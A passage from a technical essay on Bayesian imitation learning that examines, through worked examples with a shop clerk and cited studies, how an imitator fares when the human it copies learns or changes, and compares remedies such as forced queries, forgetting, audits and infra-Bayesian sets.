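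A family of this kind is a hypothesis class in the sense of Cohen and colleagues, and the Bayesian imitator finds the right member through queries. The disagreement is therefore about where the learning algorithm comes from. A designer can write it into every hypothesis, and each hypothesis can then update its own parameters as it processes the history. Otherwise, a general network has to learn the algorithm in training, which Byrnes considers unrealistic.

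The purpose of the inner learning also matters. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man player learns from humans who are all kind to the ghosts. If the designer then lets it keep learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind. A hypothesis with a learning algorithm inside it is safer in this respect, because it keeps its weight only as long as it predicts the human. None of the five theorems would cover a separate learner that a designer added to the imitator to improve its score.

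### Copying the solution or the learning

Byrnes is not convinced by research on algorithm distillation, although the 2022 experiments, in which a frozen network copied other learning programs, looked like evidence against his position. In his analogy, someone watches a friend take an hour and twenty tries to beat the final opponent in a video game, then beats it in five minutes on the second try. The observer has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. He makes a similar complaint about *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*. The copy did no better than it had seen its teacher do in any of the four learning curves he examined.

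Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*. Their network combines a transformer with a recurrent memory. Whenever the record of recent steps is full, a second transformer compresses it and the old memory into a new memory of fixed size.

The most informative experiment used UCB as the teacher, a standard method for choosing between slot machines, called "arms". UCB favors arms with a high average payout but gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. Each task had 50 pulls, then 50 distracting steps without rewards, then 50 more pulls. After training on 1,000 such tasks, the copies were tested on 100 new tasks with different payouts.

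A standard copy whose input covered only the most recent steps lost everything it had learned before the interruption and had to explore again. In effect, its hypothesis class contained only policies with a short memory, which excludes UCB. A copy with a long input and the copy with recurrent memory both kept the information. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the interruption to 100 and 200 steps, lengths absent from training, the recurrent copy still did as well as UCB, while the long-input copy got much worse. The recurrent copy also needed only 16% as much computation per action.

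They tested the method on harder tasks as well:

| Task | What the copy has to do | Result with recurrent memory | Computation compared with the standard copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkroom | Find a hidden goal among 81 squares in 20 steps | Better than all three rival methods | 19% |
| Key-to-Door | Find a hidden key, then a hidden door, in 50 steps | Better than the standard copy, worse than two methods that had extra information | 42% |
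| Meta-World | Control a simulated robot arm with objects in new places | Generally as good as the standard copy or better | 7% |

The slot-machine result counts against the strongest form of the criticism. The best arm differs from task to task, so a copy could not have found it in the training record and must have learned a rule for finding it. However, UCB needs only counts and averages, so it is one of the easy learners. Darkroom is weaker evidence, because a network could do well by learning to sweep the room and return to the place that gave a reward. On Key-to-Door, Ma and colleagues report that the teacher's poor performance held back both copies. A faithful copy of a poor learner should also perform poorly, but this result gives no sign of improvement beyond the record.

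They also derive what a perfect copy would do. Writing M for the task,

P(action | history) = Σ_M P(M | history) × P(action | history, M)

They interpret this as the copy first inferring the task and then acting as the teacher would on it. The paper doesn't simplify the formula further, but it could. The teacher doesn't know the task either and reacts only to the history, so P(action | history, M) is the same for every M, and the formula reduces to the teacher's own learning rule. As long as the history includes everything the teacher has learned from, the copy has no reason to treat its own choices as evidence. In this respect, a human who learns on the job is easier to copy than an expert with private knowledge.

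### Past the end of the record

Byrnes suggests an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations. The experimenter ends the training record well before the teacher has finished improving, then lets both the teacher and the frozen copy continue on the same task. A copy that has learned only the teacher's solutions should level off near the teacher's performance at the end of the record, whereas one that has learned how the teacher learns should keep improving as the teacher does.

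The learning clerk's error rate on refunds is 5% after 100 requests and about 0.6% after 1,000. If the record ends at 100 requests, an imitator that has copied only her habits stays at 5%, while one that has copied how she learns reaches about 0.6% after 1,000 requests, as she does. An imitator should not improve faster than she does either, so it should be judged against her own later progress. A higher score alone is weak evidence that it has copied her learning.

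In the post's discussion, one participant believed that an existing system, GLA, had already passed. GLA had trained on the history of a single learning program with randomly scrambled inputs and actions, and a graph showed it doing far better than its teacher over the first 31 episodes. Byrnes pointed out that the training data probably continued long after those episodes, when the teacher had improved. The participant agreed that he had misread the graph and that it wasn't evidence either way. He also mentioned OmniRL, a system trained on artificially generated tasks, which adapts to completely new ones but doesn't outperform a decent program trained for the task.

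The only reported result resembling the experiment is informal. A commenter used AI-written code to train a recurrent network on 50 steps of UCB's behaviour and found that the network kept learning up to step 100. The experiments by Ma and colleagues don't settle the question, because the longer histories contained more distraction but still only 100 pulls. Ma and colleagues also report that training becomes less stable and requires more computation when the memory has to work over long periods, which fits Byrnes's doubt about training recurrent networks to learn.

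A human's circumstances also change while she learns, and an experiment should include these changes. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that records of a strong learner on unchanging tasks may not teach a copy to detect change. The copy may instead learn to keep relying on what worked before. If the clerk's shop introduced new refund rules, such a copy might keep applying the old ones long after the clerk had noticed the change.

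### What the class has to include

A hypothesis class that contains a learner has to contain her learning algorithm, which takes up program length and computing time. The length is partly offset by what the program can leave out. At 16 bits per parameter, a snapshot of AlphaZero's 30 million parameters takes 480 million bits. If the history includes every game from the beginning, a program can recompute the parameters from it, and needs only the learning code and the random starting values. Code of 10,000 characters takes 80,000 bits, and a short random seed can generate the starting values. (These figures are rough illustrations.)

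A human arrives with decades of knowledge that the history doesn't include, so her program needs both a snapshot of what she knows and the algorithm by which she learns. The snapshot probably accounts for most of the program's length. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is a rough upper limit for the inborn part of how people learn. That is less than 0.01% of the 10¹⁴ bits or more that Christiano considered possible for a real human. If the class can already describe what she knows today, describing how she learns may need relatively little extra prior weight.

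Computing time is harder to reduce. Every hypothesis in the top set has to run its own learner through the whole history, and the imitator can't share this work between hypotheses that learn in different ways. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits of possibilities, far less than the code of a real learning algorithm. But 100 bits is enough to specify about 10³⁰ hypotheses. If they have equal weights, all of them could be in the top set at first, because α must be smaller than the weight of each.

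A designer who fixes most of the algorithm and leaves twenty yes-or-no choices open has about a million hypotheses, each taking 13.9 nats to specify. Running a million learners side by side is easy if they are as simple as the clerk, but not if each is the size of a modern neural network. Giles and Chan kept their class small by fixing how the demonstrator learns and listing only what she might want. To model a person who masters a new field, the designer would first have to write down a family of learning algorithms that includes that person's.

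## When the class leaves the change out

If a designer cannot write down a family of policies that includes the way the human changes, the hypothesis class will not contain the true policy. Realizability then fails, so none of the five theorems applies. The imitator still runs, but it may act with complete confidence on an outdated model of the human.

### An imitator that stops asking too soon

Let the class contain nine hypotheses about the shop clerk. Each gives a fixed rate at which she approves refunds (10%, 20% and so on up to 90%) and has a prior weight of 1/9, and α is 10⁻³. The real clerk approves 90% of requests for 5,000 steps and 10% from then on. (The example is invented, and its figures are averages that follow from the definitions of Cohen and colleagues.)

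At the first step, the lowest probability of each reply across the top set is 0.1, so the imitator asks with probability 0.8. After about 60 answers and 220 steps, only the 80% and 90% hypotheses remain in the top set, and the query probability is 0.1. As in the earlier example with the same two rates, each answer supplies only 0.037 nats of evidence between them, so the 80% hypothesis leaves the top set after about 190 answers in all, around step 1,500.

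The top set now has one member, so the query probability is exactly zero. Without new answers, the posterior weights can never change again.

When the clerk changes at step 5,000, she starts approving 10% of requests, but the imitator goes on approving 90%. Suppose ten approvals in a row would ruin the shop. The probability that any given ten consecutive requests are all approved is 10⁻¹⁰ under the changed clerk and 35% under the imitator. Theorem 5 relies on the imitator's probability for any action being at most 1 + θ times the human's. That condition fails here, because θ is zero and the imitator is nine times as likely as the clerk to approve a request.

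The cubed query probabilities add up to about 10, far below the limit in Theorem 1, so a designer who monitored only the number of questions would think the imitator was working as intended. A smaller α only delays the problem. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the value in the travel-agency simulation, the imitator would stop asking around step 7,000, after about 880 answers. The hypotheses in that simulation also describe only fixed tastes, so they cannot represent a change in taste either.

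### Forced questions and the weight of old answers

A simple repair is to make the imitator ask at a random 1% of steps, whatever its hypotheses predict. It then has about 225 answers by step 5,000. After the change, two or three forced answers are enough to bring the 80% hypothesis back into the top set, and the imitator starts asking on its own again.

The imitator still learns very slowly, because it weighs old and new answers equally. The 10% hypothesis needs about 225 new answers, one for each old one, just to match the 90% hypothesis, and collecting them takes about 5,000 steps. By then half of all the answers are approvals, so the leading hypothesis is an approval rate of 50%, which the clerk has never had. It is the only hypothesis in the top set at that point, so the imitator approves half of the requests and asks only the forced questions.

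The 10% hypothesis takes the lead only once the share of approvals among all answers falls below 14.5%. That requires about 17 new answers for each old one, or 3,750 in total. Since most of them come from forced questions, the imitator needs around 300,000 steps, which is 30 years at the clerk's pace.

Suppose the prior gives half its weight to the nine fixed rates and divides the other half equally among all single changes from one rate to another during the year's 10,000 steps. Each new answer supplies 1.76 nats of evidence for a change from 90% to 10% over no change. About 100 possible change times fall between the last old answer and the first new one, and together they start at odds of about 1 to 800. Four new answers, which take about 400 steps to arrive, are enough to overcome those odds. The number of answers needed does not grow with the length of the old record, because "no change"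 and "changed at step 5,000" explain the old answers equally well. A switching prior such as fixed share has the same advantage.

### The nearest hypothesis

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses matches the source of the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what Bayes' rule does in this case. Under regularity conditions, the posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true source. More data generally doesn't help, because it only concentrates the posterior further on that hypothesis.

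A missing hypothesis can be harmless. If a steady clerk approves 85% of requests and the class offers only 80% and 90%, the 80% hypothesis fits the clerk's decisions slightly better. The imitator eventually settles on it, and its approval rate is five percentage points too low.

For a clerk who changes, the nearest fixed rate is the one closest to the pooled answers. After 225 answers from each period, that rate is 50%, and the posterior gives it a weight of about 99.98%. Jewson explains why such certainty means little. With a correct model and enough data, a 95% credible interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, but misspecification gives the interval the wrong width, so this no longer holds.

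A single reply can also rule out the nearest hypothesis. Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each reply, which goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. If the best description of the clerk in the class is "never refunds without a receipt", one exception removes it permanently, however well it predicted everything else. Jewson describes methods that replace the logarithm with a score that penalises improbable replies less. These methods can settle on a different hypothesis than Bayes' rule would, and they usually need more data when the model is correct.

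The posterior may never converge. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted a standard linear regression, which assumes that all data points are equally noisy, to data where the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior weight shifted to ever more complicated models. Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, and learns η from the data. It tends to choose a small η when the ordinary posterior is not concentrated enough, and they call the results on their data quite encouraging.

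An η of 0.1 would make each of the clerk's answers count for a tenth as much. The imitator would then need about 1,900 answers to rule out the 80% hypothesis and, without forced questions, would keep asking until around step 15,000, so it would detect the change. But η shrinks old and new evidence equally, so with equal prior weights the ranking of the hypotheses stays the same, and the 10% hypothesis still needs 17 new answers for each old one to take the lead.

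Cohen and colleagues suggest that if the hypothesis in the class that best approximates the human rarely causes some bad event, the imitator plausibly won't cause it often either. This is reasonable for a steady human who falls between two hypotheses. If the human changes, whether it is reasonable depends on which period the best hypothesis fits. In the lock-in example, the imitator copies her earlier self almost perfectly, and the danger is that it will still behave that way after she has changed.

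Daniil Ryabko's *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (2010) recalls that in the realizable case, where the source belongs to a given set, if any predictor works for every source in the set, then so does a Bayes mixture over a countable part of it. In the nonrealizable case, the source can be anything, and the predictor only has to do about as well as the best member of the set. Ryabko's later *Things Bayes Can't Do* shows that for some sets, a predictor can achieve this but no Bayes mixture over the set can. A designer with an incomplete class therefore can't assume that a better prior over the same hypotheses will solve the problem.

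### Imitation with the wrong class

In imitation, a misspecified class does more damage than in prediction, because the imitator's errors affect the situations it meets next. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure how much. They consider episodes of H steps and a learner trained on recordings from a fixed expert, and they look for a guarantee of the form

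learner's distance from the expert ≤ C × distance of the best policy in the class + an error that vanishes with more data

where distance means the squared Hellinger distance over a whole episode. If the class contains the expert, the first term is zero and longer episodes do no harm. If it doesn't, the usual method of maximizing the probability of the recorded actions can have a C that grows in proportion to H, or is even infinite. One of their examples of a misspecified class is an expert who uses the whole history while the learner's policies see only the current state. A clerk who tires during the day has the same relation to a class of fixed habits.

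Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different estimator could avoid some of this damage in principle by keeping C constant, but it is impractical to compute. Every method that minimizes a sum of single-step errors, including those used for online imitation, has a C of at least order H in some cases. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better for one simple family of models.

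Suppose that an episode for the clerk is a day of 40 requests and that the best policy in the class is at a squared distance of 0.001 from her. Ignoring constants, ordinary training could then end at a squared distance of 0.04. The learner's probability of causing any given event can differ from hers by up to the square root of this, or 0.2. For an event that she would never cause, the limit is the squared distance itself, or 4% a day. Even with perfect training and C = 1, the limit is 0.1% a day, which allows such an event about once every four years, at 250 working days a year. Such a guarantee limits average performance but offers little protection against rare disasters.

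Asking the expert questions during the learner's own attempts helps, but the result then depends on how the learner combines its policies. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, measure success by regret, which is the learner's total error minus that of the best fixed policy in its class on the same situations. They prove that if the learner picks one policy from the class for each round, even at random, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is because the policy determines which situations the learner meets, and an environment can lead each policy to exactly the situations it gets wrong. If the learner instead draws a new policy from a weighted mixture at every step of the episode, its regret grows only like the square root of the number of rounds.

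Before the lock-in, the Bayesian imitator uses the minimum rule to combine several hypotheses and leaves cases where they disagree to the human. After the lock-in, it is in a weaker position because it acts on a single hypothesis from its class at every step.

Li and Zhang also compare the loss from an imperfect class with and without questions. Suppose that the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in 1% of situations, and that one wrong action adds at most 1 to the loss. For a day of 40 requests, their bound on the loss is 0.4 with questions and 16 without. Their expert never changes, however, so the questions correct only for the shortcomings of the class.

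### A learner mistaken for a fixed demonstrator

Learning is the change that a hypothesis class is most likely to omit. If an imitator fits a fixed error rate to the learning clerk's first 300 refunds, its estimate is between 5% and 6%, but her error rate falls to 0.2% after 3,000 refunds.

Giles and Chan ran an early simulation of the same mistake in the related task of inferring what a demonstrator wants. The demonstrator was a program moving around a 5 × 5 grid with one hole and two goals. Each goal could be worth 0 to 4 points, which gave 25 hypotheses with a prior probability of 4% each. The demonstrator slid sideways instead of going where it intended with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. One type of demonstrator knew the grid from the start and acted on this knowledge with some randomness, while the other learned from experience.

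Giles and Chan ran 150 trials for each combination of demonstrator and observer. In each trial, the observer watched 181 attempts and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. When the observer mistook a learner for someone who already knew the grid, the probability of the true hypothesis ended barely above its initial 4%. The learner's first attempts misled the observer most, because a beginner's detours look like evidence about which goal it prefers. The error from each attempt shrank as the learner approached the behaviour the observer expected. Mistaking someone who already knew the grid for a learner was about as bad.

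A roughly correct model of learning was much better than none. In a second experiment, the observer knew that the demonstrator was learning but assumed the wrong value for λ, a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how the learner passes credit back to earlier moves. When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true hypothesis a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. This is encouraging for designers who can only approximate how the human learns.

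A learner can reveal more than an expert, as in the example of the apple and the banana. Giles and Chan constructed four sets of rewards under which a demonstrator who knows the environment behaves identically. When the demonstrator was instead a learner whose choices were not too random, the observer's probability for the true set still approached 1. In small random environments, each of the learner's attempts was less informative on average than an expert's, but the learner revealed more in total over 200 attempts.

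These results come from small simulations in which the demonstrators were programs. Giles and Chan call for experiments with real people and for a check on whether their model suits human learning. The task was also to infer preferences, so the percentages don't carry over to an imitator, though the cause of the failure does.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer that sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, such as a film recommender whose user is still discovering which genres she likes. They first assume only that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall compared with the best fixed choice tends to zero. The observer can then treat the learner's latest action as the best one. When there is only one kind of situation, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

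Under this assumption, an observer cannot find out how much better one option is than another. For every method, there is some learner for which the total error grows in proportion to time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by assuming that the learner picks better options more often in a known way, and that its estimates converge to the truth at a known rate. The observer can then infer the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the learner takes each action. The observer still needs to know something about how the learner learns, but much less than its exact policy.

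### Alternatives to describing the change

A designer can also try to cope with changes without listing them. The alternatives differ most in what they say about rare bad events.

| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee | Rare bad events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the hypothesis class | Her way of changing is on the list, with weight above α | The five theorems (the last two for a fair human and environment) | Bounded, mainly useful for things she would never do |
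| Forgetting or a sliding window | Each habit is on the list and lasts longer than the memory | Old answers lose their influence | No bound |
| Permanent audits | The change shows in the answers the designer checks | A rate of false alarms and a typical delay | Only a rough limit on their frequency |
| Dynamic regret with a converging supervisor | Her changes fade, and she labels every round | Average error close to the best in the class | No bound |
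| Infra-Bayesian sets | Her probabilities stay within a set | The best result in the worst case | Bounded per step if the imitator applies the minimum rule to the set |

The examples that follow use the nine fixed approval rates again, and their figures are illustrative calculations.

### Forgetting and sliding windows

With exponential forgetting, each new answer multiplies the evidence from all earlier ones by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, the imitator never has more than about 100 answers' worth of evidence. That is 3.7 nats against the 80% hypothesis, too little to exclude it, so the imitator keeps asking at about 10% of steps for as long as the clerk works. After her change, the 10% hypothesis becomes the most probable within about 290 answers, or 1,500 steps, no matter how long the old habit lasted.

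With a factor of 0.999, the memory is equivalent to 1,000 answers, which is enough to exclude the 80% hypothesis, so the imitator stops asking. It then also stops forgetting, since only new answers shrink the old evidence, and it misses the change just as before. This lock-in returns whenever the memory is longer than about 190 answers. With a shorter memory, the imitator never stops asking.

A sliding window gives recent answers full weight and discards the rest. If the designer defines it as the last 10,000 steps, the lock-in cannot last. Once the imitator stops asking, old answers gradually drop out of the window, the 80% hypothesis returns to the top set, and the questions resume. In the long run the imitator asks about 190 questions a year, just enough to keep that hypothesis out of the top set. The weakness is that answers from before a change can delay the imitator's adjustment for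 up to a year. At the other extreme, the observer that relies on the learner's latest action has a window of length one.

The proof of Theorem 2 doesn't apply to either method, because it requires that no evidence for the true hypothesis be discarded. When memory is short, an unlucky run of replies can push the true hypothesis out of the top set, and if the questions never end, such a run will eventually happen. The true hypothesis can return later, but while it is missing, nothing prevents the imitator from taking an action that the human would never take.

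### Permanent audits

In an audit, the human answers a random sample of requests, and the designer compares her answers with the imitator's predictions. These answers only have to look different enough from the old record, whereas her answers to the forced questions have to outweigh it.

Suppose the designer audits 1% of requests and raises the alarm when at least six of the last ten audited replies are refusals. If the clerk still approves 90%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1.5% a year. After she drops to approving 10%, the alarm usually comes within six or seven audits, or 600 to 700 steps. The designer can then restart the imitator from its prior weights, and it needs about 190 answers to learn the new rate.

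This doesn't require a description of the change, but the restarted class must contain her new habit. The test also has to suit the change. This rule could easily miss a drop in the approval rate from 90% to 80% for more than a year.

If n random audits find no disagreement, the designer can say with 95% confidence that disagreements occur in fewer than about 3/n of cases. A year with 100 such audits gives a limit of 3%. A limit of one in a million would take three million audits, or 300 years of work for this clerk even if she answered every request herself. That limit would also hold only if neither she nor the imitator changed during that time.

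### A supervisor who is still improving

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, study a supervisor who improves with practice, such as a person learning to control an unfamiliar robot. Her corrections approach those of a final, practised version of herself. In each round, the learner acts, the current supervisor says what she would have done in every situation it met, and the learner updates. The learner succeeds if it agrees with the final supervisor, even though the earlier corrections came from less practised versions of her.

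The main result separates the problem into two parts:

regret against the final supervisor ≤ ordinary regret + 4δ × the sum over rounds of her average distance from her final self

Here δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. If her distance from her final self tends to zero, the second term grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the average regret per round also tends to zero. The result assumes that the error is a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) function of the learner's parameters.

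The bound works well for a gradual learner. Suppose δ is 1 and the clerk's distance from her final habit shrinks like her error rate, as 0.3/(1 + N/20). Over 10,000 rounds the distances add up to about 37, so the second term is at most 150, or 0.015 per round. For an abrupt change of 0.8 halfway through, the same term is 16,000, which is more than the largest possible total error, so the bound gives no information.

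Balakrishna and colleagues also prove a version for dynamic regret, which compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round's situations. Their result requires that small changes in the learner's policy only slightly affect the situations it encounters, a condition that Cheng and Boots showed in 2018 to be necessary. The condition alone is not enough. It also holds in Li and Zhang's setting, where the errors are not bowl-shaped. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm in that setting can keep dynamic regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds in every case.

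In the experiments, the supervisor was a planning program rather than a human, and it improved as it learned how the robot moves. The learner nearly matched it on simulated and real robot arms, and could choose actions 20 to 80 times faster.

As a replacement for the Bayesian imitator, the method has two drawbacks. The supervisor has to label every round, so the questions never become less frequent. The guarantee also covers only average error, and an average of 0.001 over 10,000 rounds allows ten completely wrong actions, any of which could be disastrous.

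### Sets of policies instead of single policies

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for cases where no hypothesis is exactly right. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and doesn't specify which one is true. The agent chooses the action whose worst-case expected result across the set is best. The aim is a guarantee that holds whenever one of the sets contains the true environment. This condition is much weaker than realizability because a set can leave most of the world unspecified.

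Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that pursue rewards. The five theorems don't cover hypotheses of this kind, but the minimum rule extends to them easily. For example, a hypothesis might say that she approves between 80% and 90% of requests, and that the rate may move within this range in any way. The lowest probabilities are then 0.8 for approving and 0.1 for refusing, so the imitator asks at the remaining 10% of steps. This one hypothesis covers every path the rate could take within the range, including endless random changes, which no list of single policies could contain.

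But the imitator never stops asking the clerk questions, because no answer lets it predict where in the range she will be next. The query probability therefore stays equal to the width of the range. Covering the change from 90% to 10% takes a range 80 points wide, so the clerk answers 80% of requests herself. A designer could include both the narrow and the wide range, but would then need a rule for deciding when the clerk has left the narrow one, which Theorem 2 doesn't provide.

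The sets preserve the protection against rare events that the other alternatives lack. If her true probabilities lie within the set, the lowest probability in the set never exceeds hers, so the imitator never does anything that she would never do. For a fair human and environment, its probability for any action is again at most 1 + θ times hers. With the narrow range, this factor is 1.1 per step, or about 14,000 over 100 steps, so an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the human stays below 1.4% under the imitator. With the wide range, the factor over 100 steps is about 3 × 10²⁵, so only events that are practically impossible for her are sure to remain unlikely for the imitator.
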